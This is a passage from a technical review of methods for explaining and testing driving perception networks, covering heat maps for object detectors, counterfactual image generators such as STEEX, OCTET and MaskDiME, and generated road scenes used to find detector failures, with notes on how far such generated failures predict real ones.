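Most of these experiments used networks that give one label to a whole picture, but a street frame may contain dozens of road users. Grad-CAM applies its weights to the entire grid, so the map for the man on the pavement also highlights other places where the same features occur. It might highlight the woman between the vans, for whom the detector returned no box, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that she contributed to the man's score.

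*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presented D-RISE, which makes a separate heat map for each object. It hides random parts of the image in many copies, runs the detector on each copy and checks how well the resulting boxes match the original in position and class. It then averages the masks, giving the most weight to those that left a good match. Older masking methods explain the class but not the position of the box, according to *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024). D-RISE needs no access to the detector's internals, but it is slow, since 3,000 masked copies would take 100 seconds at 30 runs per second. It also explains one frame at a time, so it could not have shown how Uber's software lost an object's history whenever the label changed.

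A missed pedestrian is harder to explain, because there is no box whose score the software could trace back, so engineers have to supply a target themselves. With D-RISE, they can use the true box a person has drawn around the missed object. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, uses the nearest of the detector's internal candidate boxes. In one example, the map for a missed motorcycle highlighted its tank and right throttle, but its "motorcycle" score was 0.13, below the cut-off of 0.5. The detector had therefore picked up parts of the motorcycle but scored them too low. The score is at least as informative as the map, because it rules out the possibility that suppression deleted a high-scoring box.

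*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced missed objects to the detector component that had failed, without using heat maps. It defined five such failure mechanisms and measured them in two well-known detectors. The mix of mechanisms differed significantly between standard benchmark photographs and images from robots, so a diagnosis made on benchmark data may not hold for a car.

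All these methods require someone to know that an object was missed. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, far too many for people to check. A detector's internal features can help find the missed objects. In *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), most traffic signs that a detector missed still produced strong responses in its feature maps, and a second classifier used those responses to raise an alarm.

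A detection can be false even when its heat map looks normal. *FFAM* (2024) made heat maps for lidar detectors and found that the average map for false detections resembled the one for correct detections. This matters most for pedestrian detections, which made up about 35% of the false detections but only 12% of the correct ones.

Heat maps may also be least faithful where the network performs worst. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on networks that detect fake images from 20 generators. The better a network was at recognising a generator's fakes, the more faithful its maps were (correlation 0.94). For generators whose fakes it could not recognise, the highlighted regions were unrelated to those that affected its score. If pedestrian detectors behave the same way, heat maps would be least reliable for the errors that safety engineers most need to explain.

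### The defence of heat maps

Heat maps have nevertheless exposed real shortcuts. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues cites a well-known case in which LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Some methods also pass the randomisation test. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM's maps collapsed, as they should, when the classifier's last layers were randomised. It also reports that the sharper maps from a variant, Grad-CAM++, were less faithful because they marked only the fingers, while the network used the whole hand. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with 1,150 participants, some heat maps helped people predict a classifier's answers, but none of the usual faithfulness scores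 indicated which maps would help.

However, a method's success on one network is a poor guide to its success on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers, from older convolutional networks to several kinds of transformer, the design that now dominates computer vision. The average correlation between the methods' rankings on different networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On the older ResNet-50, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the box around the object 98% of the time. On one newer transformer it did so 55% of the time, less than the 61% expected of a random point. The paper also scored six of the methods against exact outlines instead of boxes. Averaged over 1,000 images, none of the six placed more than 60% of its highlighting on the object on any network. This alone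 does not make a map unfaithful, because a network may have good reason to use the background, but engineers must validate a method on the network in their own car.

By 2026, researchers were debating what heat maps and similar methods are for, rather than which map is best. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) holds that these methods give only partial explanations and belong among the tools developers use to study and improve models. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, consider the methods mature and want researchers to use them to compare how interpretable different networks are. They stress that trust and certification depend on independent evaluators, not on experts who find what they already expected, and that only measurement can establish whether such evaluators understand a model. This demand is sensible for safety assurance,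 because a developer can use an unreliable map as a source of ideas and discard the bad ones, but an assessor who accepts it as evidence has no later chance to correct the mistake.

### Tests for any newer method

These experiments yield a set of tests that also apply to explanations in the form of sentences or generated images:

- Randomise the network's weights and check that the explanation changes. For a VLM that comments on a detector, engineers can also swap in a second detector that returns the same boxes for a different, known reason.
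- Remove the stated cause and run the network again. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a map only if deleting what it highlights moves the score clearly more than deleting random regions does. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that such results depend on the size of the deleted patches and on what replaces them, so engineers should try several versions.
- Plant a shortcut in a network, keep it secret from the people who judge the explanations, and count how often they find it. Then show them a sound network with the same cue in the picture, and count the false alarms.
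- Test on misses and false detections, in the car's own network and operating conditions, as well as on images the network gets right.
- Ask people outside the development team to predict the network's output on new images, and compare those who have the explanation with those who don't.

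## Generated images that show what would change a network's output

An engineer can test a suspicion about a network by deleting part of an image and running the network again. With an image generator, software can also search for a change that alters the output. The engineer names a different output, such as "stop" for a frame that the network labelled "move forward", and the software looks for a realistic street image that is similar to the original but produces that output. The differences between this counterfactual image and the original serve as the explanation. The search runs the network on every candidate image, so the result, unlike a VLM's comment, depends on how the network responds. It is less clear what can be concluded from a changed output about why the network gave the original one.

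### The search for a nearby image

The search needs a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image. The software first finds a code $z$ for the original image $x$, so that $G(z)$ looks like $x$. It then looks for a second code $z'$ that solves

$$\min_{z'} \; L\big(f(G(z')),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z')$$

Here $f$ is the network under test and $y'$ is the output the engineer asked for. The loss $L$ measures how far the network's output on the new image is from $y'$, and $d(z, z')$ measures how far the new code is from the old one. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. A small $\lambda$ lets the output change easily, but the street may become unrecognisable. A large $\lambda$ may keep the image so close to the original that the output never changes.

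The software starts at $z' = z$ and repeatedly uses gradients to move all the numbers in the code slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Computing these gradients requires access to the network's weights.

Running the same search directly on the pixels, without a generator, would usually produce an adversarial example, an image with changes that alter the output but are too faint for a person to notice. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the change means anything to a person. A generator trained on street photographs mostly produces things that occur in streets, so a search among its codes is less likely to end in a meaningless change.

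### STEEX and a stop-or-go classifier

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) applied this search to driving scenes in *STEEX*. The network they tested takes a whole camera frame and outputs either "move forward" or "stop or slow down". It doesn't output bounding boxes, so it resembles a very small end-to-end driving model more than a perception network. They trained it on BDD-OIA, about 20,000 street scenes labelled with the actions each situation allows.

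Their generator is a GAN (generative adversarial network), which developers train against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It takes a layout $S$, which assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes such as "road" or "car", and one vector $z_c$ per class that describes its appearance. The search keeps the layout fixed and adjusts only the appearance:

$$\min_{z'} \; L\big(f(G(S, z')),\, y'\big) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert z_c - z'_c \rVert^2$$

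With $\lambda = 0.3$ and 100 steps, the search flipped the classifier's output for more than 99.5% of the images. The fixed layout keeps the street recognisable but prevents cars from moving, appearing or vanishing. All cars share one vector, so the search tends to change every car at once.

In one frame where the classifier's output was "stop", the search turned a traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. To find out whether both changes were necessary, the team let the search alter only the traffic light. The output still changed to "move forward", although a stopped car blocked the way. Other searches, confined to buildings, added a green gleam to a façade to get "move forward" and a red one to get "stop". Few engineers would have thought of testing façades, and they can easily check whether these gleams affect the output by painting them onto real photographs.

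Jacob and colleagues checked whether the explanations depend on the network. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a face is young, one using only the top of the picture, one the middle and one the bottom. Compared with the searches for the other two classifiers, the search changed mainly hats and hair for the top classifier, noses, glasses and eyes for the middle one, and necks, necklaces and clothes for the bottom one. Some heat maps did worse than this in the randomisation tests. However, the check used portraits rather than street scenes, and Jacob and colleagues did not test whether people learn anything from the images.

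### OCTET and the planted flaw

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes the fixed layout. Its generator, BlobGAN, builds a street scene from 40 elliptical blobs. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a vector for its appearance. During training, many blobs come to represent particular things, such as a car in the middle of the frame. The distance term adds up the absolute changes to each blob, which favours altering a few objects over altering everything slightly. The search can therefore move a single car or add a new one, and engineers can restrict it to chosen blobs.

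The team explained classifiers for four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. In one frame, the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not output "stop". The search showed that it would have if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. When the team restricted the search to adding cars, they were surprised to find that a second vehicle with its brake lights on would also have been enough.

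They also ran a study with 40 volunteers who knew something about deep learning. The classifier in the study predicted whether the car could turn right, but the team had deliberately trained it with a flaw that let a car on the left also change its answer. Everyone saw 16 images with the classifier's outputs, and half the volunteers also saw a counterfactual image with each one. All of them then predicted the classifier's output on 12 new images without any explanations. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time and the others 52.5%, hardly better than guessing. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, 65% of the first group mentioned cars on the left, and nobody in the other group did. One volunteer suggested that the developers had caused the flaw by mirroring training images without changing the labels.

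This study is the best evidence in these papers that counterfactual images help people find a flaw they do not know about, but about a third of the people who saw the counterfactuals missed the flaw. Participants did not see a classifier without such a flaw, so it is unknown how often people would report a flaw that isn't there. The study also did not compare counterfactuals with heat maps.

### What diffusion models changed

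A GAN has to compress a whole street into a code, and small details can get lost. Zemni and colleagues report that STEEX's reconstructions sometimes lost lane markings and brake lights before the search had even begun. Diffusion methods avoid much of this loss because they start from the original image with some noise added. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, proceed as follows:

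1. Add noise to the original image, up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule. The noise hides detail but leaves the rough scene.
2. Estimate in one calculation what the image would look like without noise, and run the classifier on that estimate, since it was built for clean images.
3. Compute which pixel changes would bring the classifier closer to the desired output, with penalties for straying from the original.
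4. Select the 10% of pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. Remove a little noise there while following the gradient, and elsewhere use the original image with the matching amount of noise.
5. Repeat until no noise is left.

The noisy image replaces the code, and the penalties replace the distance $d$. DiME, the first diffusion method for this purpose, ran the rest of the denoising process at every step to obtain a clean image. That takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026). MaskDiME was more than 30 times faster on photographs of faces.

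Guo and colleagues also compared methods on two sets of driving images, using classifiers that chose between moving forward and slowing down. The table gives the share of outputs each method flipped and its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A lower FID means the generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

| Method | FID, BDD100K | Outputs flipped, BDD100K | FID, BDD-OIA | Outputs flipped, BDD-OIA |
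|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 58.8 | 99.5% | – | – |
| TiME (guided by text) | 51.5 | 81.8% | – | – |
| DiME | 7.9 | 90.5% | 13.7 | 91.7% |
| ACE (its version with the lowest FID) | 1.0 | 99.9% | 2.1 | 99.9% |
| MaskDiME | 3.2 | 100% | 5.4 | 100% |

ACE, a two-stage diffusion method from 2023, has the lowest FID, though Guo and colleagues judged their own edits easier to recognise, for example when a traffic light had to change colour. FID is also biased in favour of methods that copy most of the original image. When they compared the edited images with a separate half of the dataset, MaskDiME's score on BDD-OIA rose from 5.4 to 23.4 and ACE's from 2.1 to 22.1, so copied pixels probably account for part of the original advantage.

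Two later methods from the same Danish university are even faster. In two 2026 papers, Zeng, Guo and colleagues report that *FiRe* runs at about three times MaskDiME's speed on faces and chest X-rays, and that *CLEAR* runs at 2.5 times its speed. At each step, the generator pushes the image towards something natural and the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the desired output, but these two directions may oppose each other. When they do, CLEAR weakens the part of the classifier's push that opposes the generator and leaves the part at right angles to it unchanged. It halves the opposing part if the cosine of the angle between the two directions is −0.25, and removes it at −0.5 or below. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, CLEAR flipped 99.6% of outputs with an FID of 2.2, compared with 2.5 for MaskDiME. The CLEAR experiments covered faces and pairs of animals, but no driving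 scenes.

### A pedestrian and a wet road

None of these scores measures whether the changed feature is the one that determined the network's output. Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian on a wet road and the classifier outputs "stop". Let $p$ be how clearly the pedestrian is visible and $w$ how wet the road looks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are 0.9 in this frame. Network A outputs "stop" whenever $p$ is above 0.5 and ignores the road. Network B outputs "stop" whenever $w$ is above 0.5 and ignores the pedestrian, so it would not output "stop" for a pedestrian on a dry road.

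Now suppose pedestrians nearly always appeared on wet roads in the generator's training photographs, and dry roads were empty. The generator might then have one number $u$ in its code that controls both factors, so that $p = w = u$. To flip either network, the search must lower $u$ from 0.9 to just under 0.5. The engineer gets the same image of a faded pedestrian on a drying road for both networks. She would probably conclude that the pedestrian was decisive, which would be wrong for Network B.

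A better generator does not necessarily solve this. Give it a second number $v$, initially 0, that separates the factors weakly because it had few mixed examples to learn from:

$$p = u + 0.2v, \qquad w = u - 0.2v$$

The search could now fade the pedestrian without changing the road by lowering $u$ by 0.2 and $v$ by 1, which moves the code a distance of 1.02. Lowering $u$ by 0.385 and $v$ by 0.077 fades the pedestrian just as much but moves the code only 0.39, so the distance penalty favours this second change. The second change also lowers the wetness by 0.37, although wetness doesn't affect Network A's output. The penalty is meant to keep the change small, but here it spreads the change across both factors.

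Only images that mix the factors can distinguish the two networks:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, wet road (the original) | Stop | Stop |
| No pedestrian, dry road (the counterfactual) | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian, dry road | Stop | Go |
| No pedestrian, wet road | Go | Stop |

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) ran a real experiment with a similar structure in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They trained a network on generated pictures of a small square on a background, where the brightness of the two was correlated, and the network came to rely mainly on the background. They then measured how often successful counterfactuals changed the background, relative to how often it was really the dominant factor. DiME scored 0%, a faster variant called FastDiME 7% and ACE 37%. These methods flipped some of the network's outputs,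 but mostly without changing the background.

The usual idea of realism makes the problem worse. One standard score for counterfactual images of faces is higher when an edit's side effects follow the correlations in the training data. By that standard, the edit that removes the pedestrian and dries the road would score higher than the one that removes only the pedestrian. Oueslati and colleagues likewise consider it an advantage that their edits preserve correlations between features. That helps make a picture believable, but an engineer looking for a cause needs unusual combinations of features.

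Several remedies change one factor at a time. STEEX can restrict the search to one class and OCTET to one object, which works if the engineer already suspects the right one. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) describes a diffusion method that gives each object or part its own code, which is intended to prevent edits that change several factors at once. Engineers can also remove a single object from a real frame and run the model again, as researchers have done with driving VLAs.

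*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) makes the separation systematic. The method uses a large, general-purpose vision network and a dictionary of directions in its internal numbers, each meant to stand for one concept. It moves an image along one direction at a time, draws the result and records whether the classifier's output flips. The researchers used it to rank 6,144 directions for a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars on railways. One high-ranking direction was automatically labelled "tracks", and edits along it flipped the output 40 times. The before-and-after images showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, not rails in general, so the label alone would have misled an engineer. Retraining the classifier to ignore this view raised its average accuracy across groups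 of images from 96.4% to 97.2%. The method would help with the wet road, however, only if the dictionary had separate directions for pedestrians and wetness and the generator could draw one without the other.

### What a flipped output proves

When an engineer changes an image and the network's output flips, this proves that the changes together were enough to alter the output on that image. A heat map alone cannot prove this. But the visible difference may not have been the cause, for several reasons.

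Reconstructing an image in the generator can change the classifier's output before the search for a counterfactual begins. Zemni and colleagues found that 91.3% of OCTET's reconstructed street images kept the classifier's original output. The figure fell to 73% when they left out a term that makes the reconstruction match the original in the classifier's features. Engineers can discard frames whose output changed, or compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original. MaskDiME and CLEAR reduce the problem by copying original pixels wherever they make no edit.

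A realistic image can also work like adversarial noise, because the search may exploit a small irregularity in the network while the visible edit has little effect. To detect this, Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first from different starting weights, and ran the counterfactuals through both. In one test, a classifier for smiles had learned to rely partly on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. DiME flipped its output for 88.5% of the images, but only 12% of those flips worked on the copy. The team's own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), searches on a smoothed imitation of the network and checks the result on the original. It flipped the output for 94% of the images, and all of those flips worked on the copy. For a transformer, a newer type of network, 64% of the flips worked on the copy.

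The smoothing in the copy test helps engineers find the features a network generally relies on, but it may hide the narrow errors that matter most on the road. A car runs the original network, so a flip that works only on that network is still relevant to safety. If a slight gleam on a façade makes the car's classifier output "move forward", it hardly matters that a smoother copy would output "stop".

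There may also be several equally good counterfactuals for one image. "Stop" might become "move forward" if the light turned green, if the car ahead drove off or if its brake lights went out, and one generated image shows only one of these. Bender and colleagues treat showing only one as a failure of sufficiency, which they require of an explanation along with faithfulness (they call it fidelity) and understandability (it changes few things). After each counterfactual, SCE blocks the changes already used and searches again. For a classifier of blond hair, it found that either darkening the hair or adding a beard changed the output, which suggests that the classifier had linked blond hair with women. SCE typically finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image, with no guarantee that the list is complete. A developer who shows an assessor one counterfactual per scene could pick the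 reassuring one, even unintentionally.

Unrealistic images are another problem. A network may respond to a distorted street in ways it never would to a real one, so the change in its output reveals little about how it behaves on the road. Better generators have made this less common. But Bender and colleagues argue that exposing the right feature matters more than how good the image looks, so they also measure whether the explanations help to repair the network. In their test, a simulated expert who knew the truth judged the counterfactuals, and the team retrained the network on the results. For the network that relied on the background, retraining with SCE's images removed 93% of the remaining errors, compared with 9% for DiME's. On microscope images of tissue, where the network had learned to recognise the hospital, retraining with SCE's images removed only 22%.

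The generator's own bias is the hardest problem to measure, because an explanation can contain only what the generator can draw. STEEX and OCTET can be compared directly because both explained the same stop-or-go classifier. STEEX cannot move objects, and its images pointed to traffic lights and brake lights. When OCTET moved objects as well, its images showed that the distance to the car in front also mattered, which STEEX alone would have given no hint of. Similarly, a generator trained on few images of people pushing bicycles at night could not show that such a person had confused a network.

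Newer methods make more precise edits, but the techniques they use to do so add further biases in which changes they show. MaskDiME uses the classifier's gradients to decide where it may edit, and CLEAR uses Grad-CAM, so both depend on the kind of map that had trouble with blur. CLEAR then keeps only the largest connected patch, which covers between 5% and 30% of the image before it adds a margin. It could repaint a pedestrian, but it could hardly dry a road that filled half the frame, or change a traffic light and a distant brake light together. Weakening the part of the classifier's guidance that opposes the generator makes the result more natural, but may also hide the network's reliance on something the generator treats as unlikely.

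Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals generally can't be checked against known correct answers, which makes it difficult to confirm that they show causes. Engineers can create known answers by planting flaws in a network, as Zemni and colleagues did. When a flaw is unknown, they can repeat the search with a second generator trained on different photographs. A feature that appears in both sets of counterfactuals is less likely to be an artifact of either generator. The final check is still to test the network on real photographs with and without the feature.

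### Stop-or-go classifiers and object detectors

Almost all the driving experiments in STEEX, OCTET and MaskDiME explain classifiers that reduce a frame to a permitted action, and none explains an object detector's boxes. The only perception network they explain is a segmentation network in OCTET, which labels each pixel as part of the car's own lane, a neighbouring lane or the background. Zemni and colleagues edited parts of the network's output by hand and searched for street images that would produce the edited output. The resulting images changed lane markings and moved vehicles, and indicated that the network treats a lane behind a broken white line as driveable but not one behind a double yellow line. The paper shows a few examples and gives no success rate.

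In principle, the same search would work for a detector. For the woman between the two vans, the desired output $y'$ would be a "person" box at her position, and the loss could use the scores of the detector's candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression. The search might return an image in which her coat is brighter or the gap between the vans is wider. But it might also add a second, clearer pedestrian in the gap, so engineers would have to restrict its changes to her and the vans.

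Low image resolution is a practical obstacle. STEEX, OCTET and MaskDiME used driving images of 512 × 256 pixels, in which an adult 50 metres away is only about 15 pixels tall with a typical wide lens. OCTET's 40 blobs have to cover the road, the buildings and every vehicle, which leaves few for distant pedestrians. If the generator cannot draw the woman accurately, its images cannot show which of her features the detector needed.

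These three methods also work only on camera images, one frame at a time, so they could not have explained the lidar labels in the Tempe crash.

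## Generated road scenes that search for perception failures

A counterfactual search starts from one image and looks for a change that alters the output. Engineers who want to know where a detector fails in general can instead decide which features of a scene to vary, generate thousands of scenes and count the misses. For a pedestrian detector, the search might go like this:

1. Choose attributes and values, for example four kinds of weather, five kinds of clothing, four poses and three types of vehicle parked nearby. That makes 240 combinations.
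2. Generate a street scene for each combination, or edit a real photograph to match it. Repeat this with 16 random seeds, which give the generator different starting noise, to get 3,840 images.
3. Run the detector and check for a "person" box at the place where the software put the pedestrian.
4. Group the misses by the attributes they share.
5. Describe each group in words, such as "crouching people in dark clothes beside a van", then generate new images that fit the description and count the misses again.

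The last step guards against chance results. If the detector missed 1% of people at random, two or three of the 240 combinations would still show two or more misses among their 16 images.

### Failure rules from a video game

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, carried out all five steps using the video game Grand Theft Auto V instead of an image generator. They wrote short programs that chose random values for the weather, the time of day and each car's model, colour, heading and position, and the game rendered the scenes. They tested SqueezeDet, a detector trained on 10,000 images from the same game.

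In one scenario, a car stuck out over a traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway, and the detector failed on 34.7% of the images. The team's software then looked for simple rules that separated failures from successes. One rule picked out a particular car model, less than 8.84 metres away, in one part of the map. Few engineers would have expected nearby cars to be the harder ones to detect. The detector failed on 87.2% of 500 new images that fitted this rule. The team tried four ways of extracting rules and reported the best one on these same images, which slightly inflates this figure, but even the worst of the four reached 67.4%.

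A rule like this gives limited transparency, because an engineer can use it to predict when the network will fail but not to tell whether the encoder lost the car or the head scored it too low. Kim and colleagues also sorted the images by which features were active in one of the network's layers. This helped find rules for success, but in three of the four scenarios the best rule for failure came from a method that ignored the network's internal activations.

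### SCROD and the purple coupe

A game contains only the cars and streets its designers built. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023) replaces the game with a chain of generative models. SCROD (segment, control, rotate, outpaint, detect) starts from a photograph of a car seen from the side. One model cuts out the car, a second repaints it in the requested colour, and a third redraws it from another angle. The software then sets the car's size and position, and a last model paints a street around it. The chain takes about 50 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics chip.

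The team, from Bosch and the University of Tübingen, first placed the cars on 11 plain background colours and ran general-purpose detectors on them. Some errors were specific to one detector. FasterRCNN2 always labelled a small sports car turned by 50 degrees on a grey background as an "airplane", while RetinaNet2 was wrong in 4% of cases and YOLOv5x6 was never wrong. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator cannot have caused such errors, because other detectors recognised the car. That argument doesn't apply to a black sports car turned by 90 degrees on a blue background, on which all five detectors failed 83–98% of the time. For that combination, the evidence is the team's report that they inspected the pictures and that these do show cars.

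In the most striking example, a detector called FCOS labelled a purple coupe, shown in fog against a painted street, "suitcase" in all 16 images when the car was turned by 80 degrees and "car" in all 16 when it was turned by 70. No ordinary test set would contain the same purple coupe at both angles. However, the 16 seeds changed only the background, and each angle used a single generated picture of the car. A small flaw in the picture at 80 degrees could have caused all 16 errors, so they count for little more than a single observation.

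SCROD could place only one car in the centre of the picture. Its successor, BEV2EGO, places two on a road, so one can partly hide the other. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, used BEV2EGO to build 1,200 scenes with nine seeds each. They scored detectors from 0 (full confidence in every car) to 100 (no car found). YOLOv5x6 did best of five detectors on a standard benchmark, but it scored 31.5 on these scenes, compared with 11.2 for FasterRCNN2. A good average on ordinary photographs was therefore a poor guide to performance on awkward arrangements of cars.

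### The same car in new surroundings

Trying every combination wastes most of the images on scenes the detector handles well. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) steered the generator towards failures in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*. They kept the vehicle from a photograph and had a diffusion model regenerate everything around it, with prompts for conditions such as fog, snow, glare or autumn leaves. During generation, their software also calculated which change to the noise would increase the detector's error, and shifted the noise in that direction. Since the vehicle stays the same, a new error should come from the surroundings.

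The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images, by missing the vehicle, mislabelling it or reporting objects that were not there. The paper gives similarity scores for 76 images, and 5 failures among 76 would be 6.58%, so the figure may rest on a very small sample. It also can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails in fog or snow, because the software was designed to find failures.

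To describe the failures in words, the team gave GPT-4o a Grad-CAM heat map of each image and asked what might have misled the detector. They withheld the detector's output to avoid biasing the answer. The team checked the captions manually and judged that 99% of those for the car images described the picture and the heat map accurately. But only 24% of the detection errors suggested in the captions had occurred. When the detector had made no error, only 17% of the captions correctly suggested none. A typical caption attributed the error to attention spread too widely over the road and the landscape, an explanation that would fit almost any heat map. Zarei and colleagues propose giving GPT-4o the detector's output in future. That should reduce the number of invented errors, but the stated causes would still be guesses.

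The researchers' own comparison of the images is more useful. Images with failures often had low contrast, fog or autumn foliage, while those without errors tended to have high contrast and bright green leaves. Engineers could test whether foliage causes failures by generating scenes that differ only in their foliage, but the team leaves such tests to future work.

### Edited photographs and thirteen segmentation networks

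*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, on real photographs edited one attribute at a time. A vision-language model describes the photograph, a language model rewrites one attribute in the description, and a diffusion model repaints the object or the whole scene to match. The objects keep their outlines, so the original pixel labels still apply. To test geometry, the software shrinks or moves an object, adjusts its label and fills the gap it leaves.

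The photographs come from Pascal VOC and COCO, two general collections that are not mainly about driving. The scores below are averages over the 13 networks and measure how well the predicted area for each class overlaps the true area, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Version of the photographs | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 44.6 |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 83.2 | 43.9 |
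| Different colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Different material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Different weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Different style, such as a painting | 76.2 | 35.6 |

The second row is a control that the other searches lack. The team added noise to each photograph and then removed it without changing the description. This lowered the score by about one point, so the generator's basic process accounts for little of the larger drops.

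Yin and colleagues conclude that changing an object's material does the most damage. This holds for Pascal VOC, but on COCO changes of weather and style both lowered the average more. Shrinking or moving objects led to drops of at most about 3.5 points on either dataset. When the generator makes an object wooden, it may also turn it brown, but changing colour alone led to a drop of less than three points on Pascal VOC, so colour can hardly account for the 23-point drop from changing material. A more serious problem for road safety is that a car is unlikely to meet many wooden or stone vehicles.

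The newest networks, which accept free-text class names, kept 90–94% of their score under the appearance edits to Pascal VOC, while older convolutional networks kept 81–86%. The newest networks had no such advantage when objects were shrunk or moved.

### Wrong labels and faulty pictures

When a generated picture doesn't match the request, its label is wrong. Suppose engineers request 3,000 pictures of pedestrians, but 2% contain no recognisable person. Even a perfect detector would be scored as missing all 60. If the real detector also missed 0.5% of the people who are there, or about 15, the generator would have caused four out of five apparent misses. People can separate the real misses from the false ones by looking at 75 pictures. Finding the opposite error takes far more work. If the engineers asked for heavy rain and the generator drew a drizzle, a correct detection would be counted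 as a success in heavy rain, and nobody would have a reason to check that picture.

Each of these projects produced faulty images. Grand Theft Auto V added pedestrians that Kim and colleagues had not requested, and the detector often labelled them as cars. Zarei and colleagues noticed uneven road markings and unnatural objects. Boreiko and colleagues tried a standard model for painting the background, but it put some cars on top of trees. It also often enlarged the cars, so the recorded boxes no longer fitted them. The team reduced both problems by also giving the generator a map of the road.

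Filtering out bad images can bias a test too. Yin and colleagues ran another segmentation network on their edited images and discarded pixels where its error was more than twice, or less than half, the average for that class. This removes many artefacts, but it can also remove places where the edit really does confuse segmentation networks, which are what the search is meant to find. They also left out people and animals facing the camera, because the generator distorted their faces. For the appearance edits, they used only photographs in which the largest object filled more than a fifth of the frame, so the benchmark provides little evidence about distant pedestrians.

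### When a generated failure predicts a real one

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on this question in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They wanted to predict how well each of 40 segmentation networks, trained only on Cityscapes, a set of German-style street scenes in clear weather, would work at night, in rain, snow and fog, and on Indian roads. They generated images with a version of Stable Diffusion, giving it the pixel labels of real Cityscapes images and a prompt that ended, for example, "in snow". Its extra training included no driving images from the new conditions.

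They then compared each network's score on the generated images with its score on real photographs of the same condition. The correlation was 0.85 for night and snow, 0.86 for rain, 0.77 for fog and 0.71 for India. A larger generator raised the figures for fog and India to 0.89 and 0.93. At night, the generated images predicted real performance more than twice as well as the networks' clear-weather scores did. About 500 images were enough for a stable result.

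An engineer could reasonably use this method to choose between networks for night driving, but a specific failure found in the generated scenes may not occur in real ones. For example, one network might miss cyclists in generated night scenes and people in dark coats in real ones, while a second network makes half as many of both errors. Scores on the generated scenes would rank the two networks correctly, but engineers who used those scenes to decide what to fix would work on detecting cyclists instead of people in dark coats.

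BEV2EGO comes closer to testing a particular cause. Its developers made 600 frames with varying amounts of overlap by cutting cars out of real photographs and sliding one in front of another. Scores on these frames and on comparable generated scenes had an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the frames were composites, and overlap was the only attribute tested. Boreiko and colleagues say they generated images because no collection of real photographs matches their scenes in colour, angle, position and car type. Engineers need a generator most for rare combinations of such attributes, where its output is also hardest to check.

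A low FID score, which means that generated images closely resemble real ones, is also no substitute for a comparison with real failures. Yin and colleagues calculated FID between generated weather images and real photographs in four conditions. Their own method scored best in fog (137) and worst at night (187), where an older GAN-based method scored 154. They suspect that diffusion models handle light and brightness poorly. The images from Loiseau and colleagues were also closest to real ones in fog and furthest from them at night, yet with the standard generator they predicted the networks' real scores better at night than in fog. Four conditions are too few to establish a pattern.

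Yin and colleagues also found that Loiseau's generator sometimes changed the street layout, which makes some of the reused labels wrong. A ranking of networks can still be correct if the wrong labels lower every network's score by about the same amount, but a list of individual failures is unreliable because each wrong label may add a false entry.

A generated failure is more credible if it recurs when the software regenerates the object, disappears when engineers change the suspected attribute, and does not occur on an unedited reconstruction. Engineers can then check it by staging or collecting a few dozen real examples. They can't check a search that found nothing this way, because it gives them no particular scene to stage.

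### Waymo's world model

Almost all of these searches used single camera images, whereas a driving world model generates a moving scene that responds to what the car does. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera and lidar data. Waymo's engineers can change a simulation with a text prompt, a different driving input or a new scene layout. The company's examples of rare events include a tornado and an elephant.

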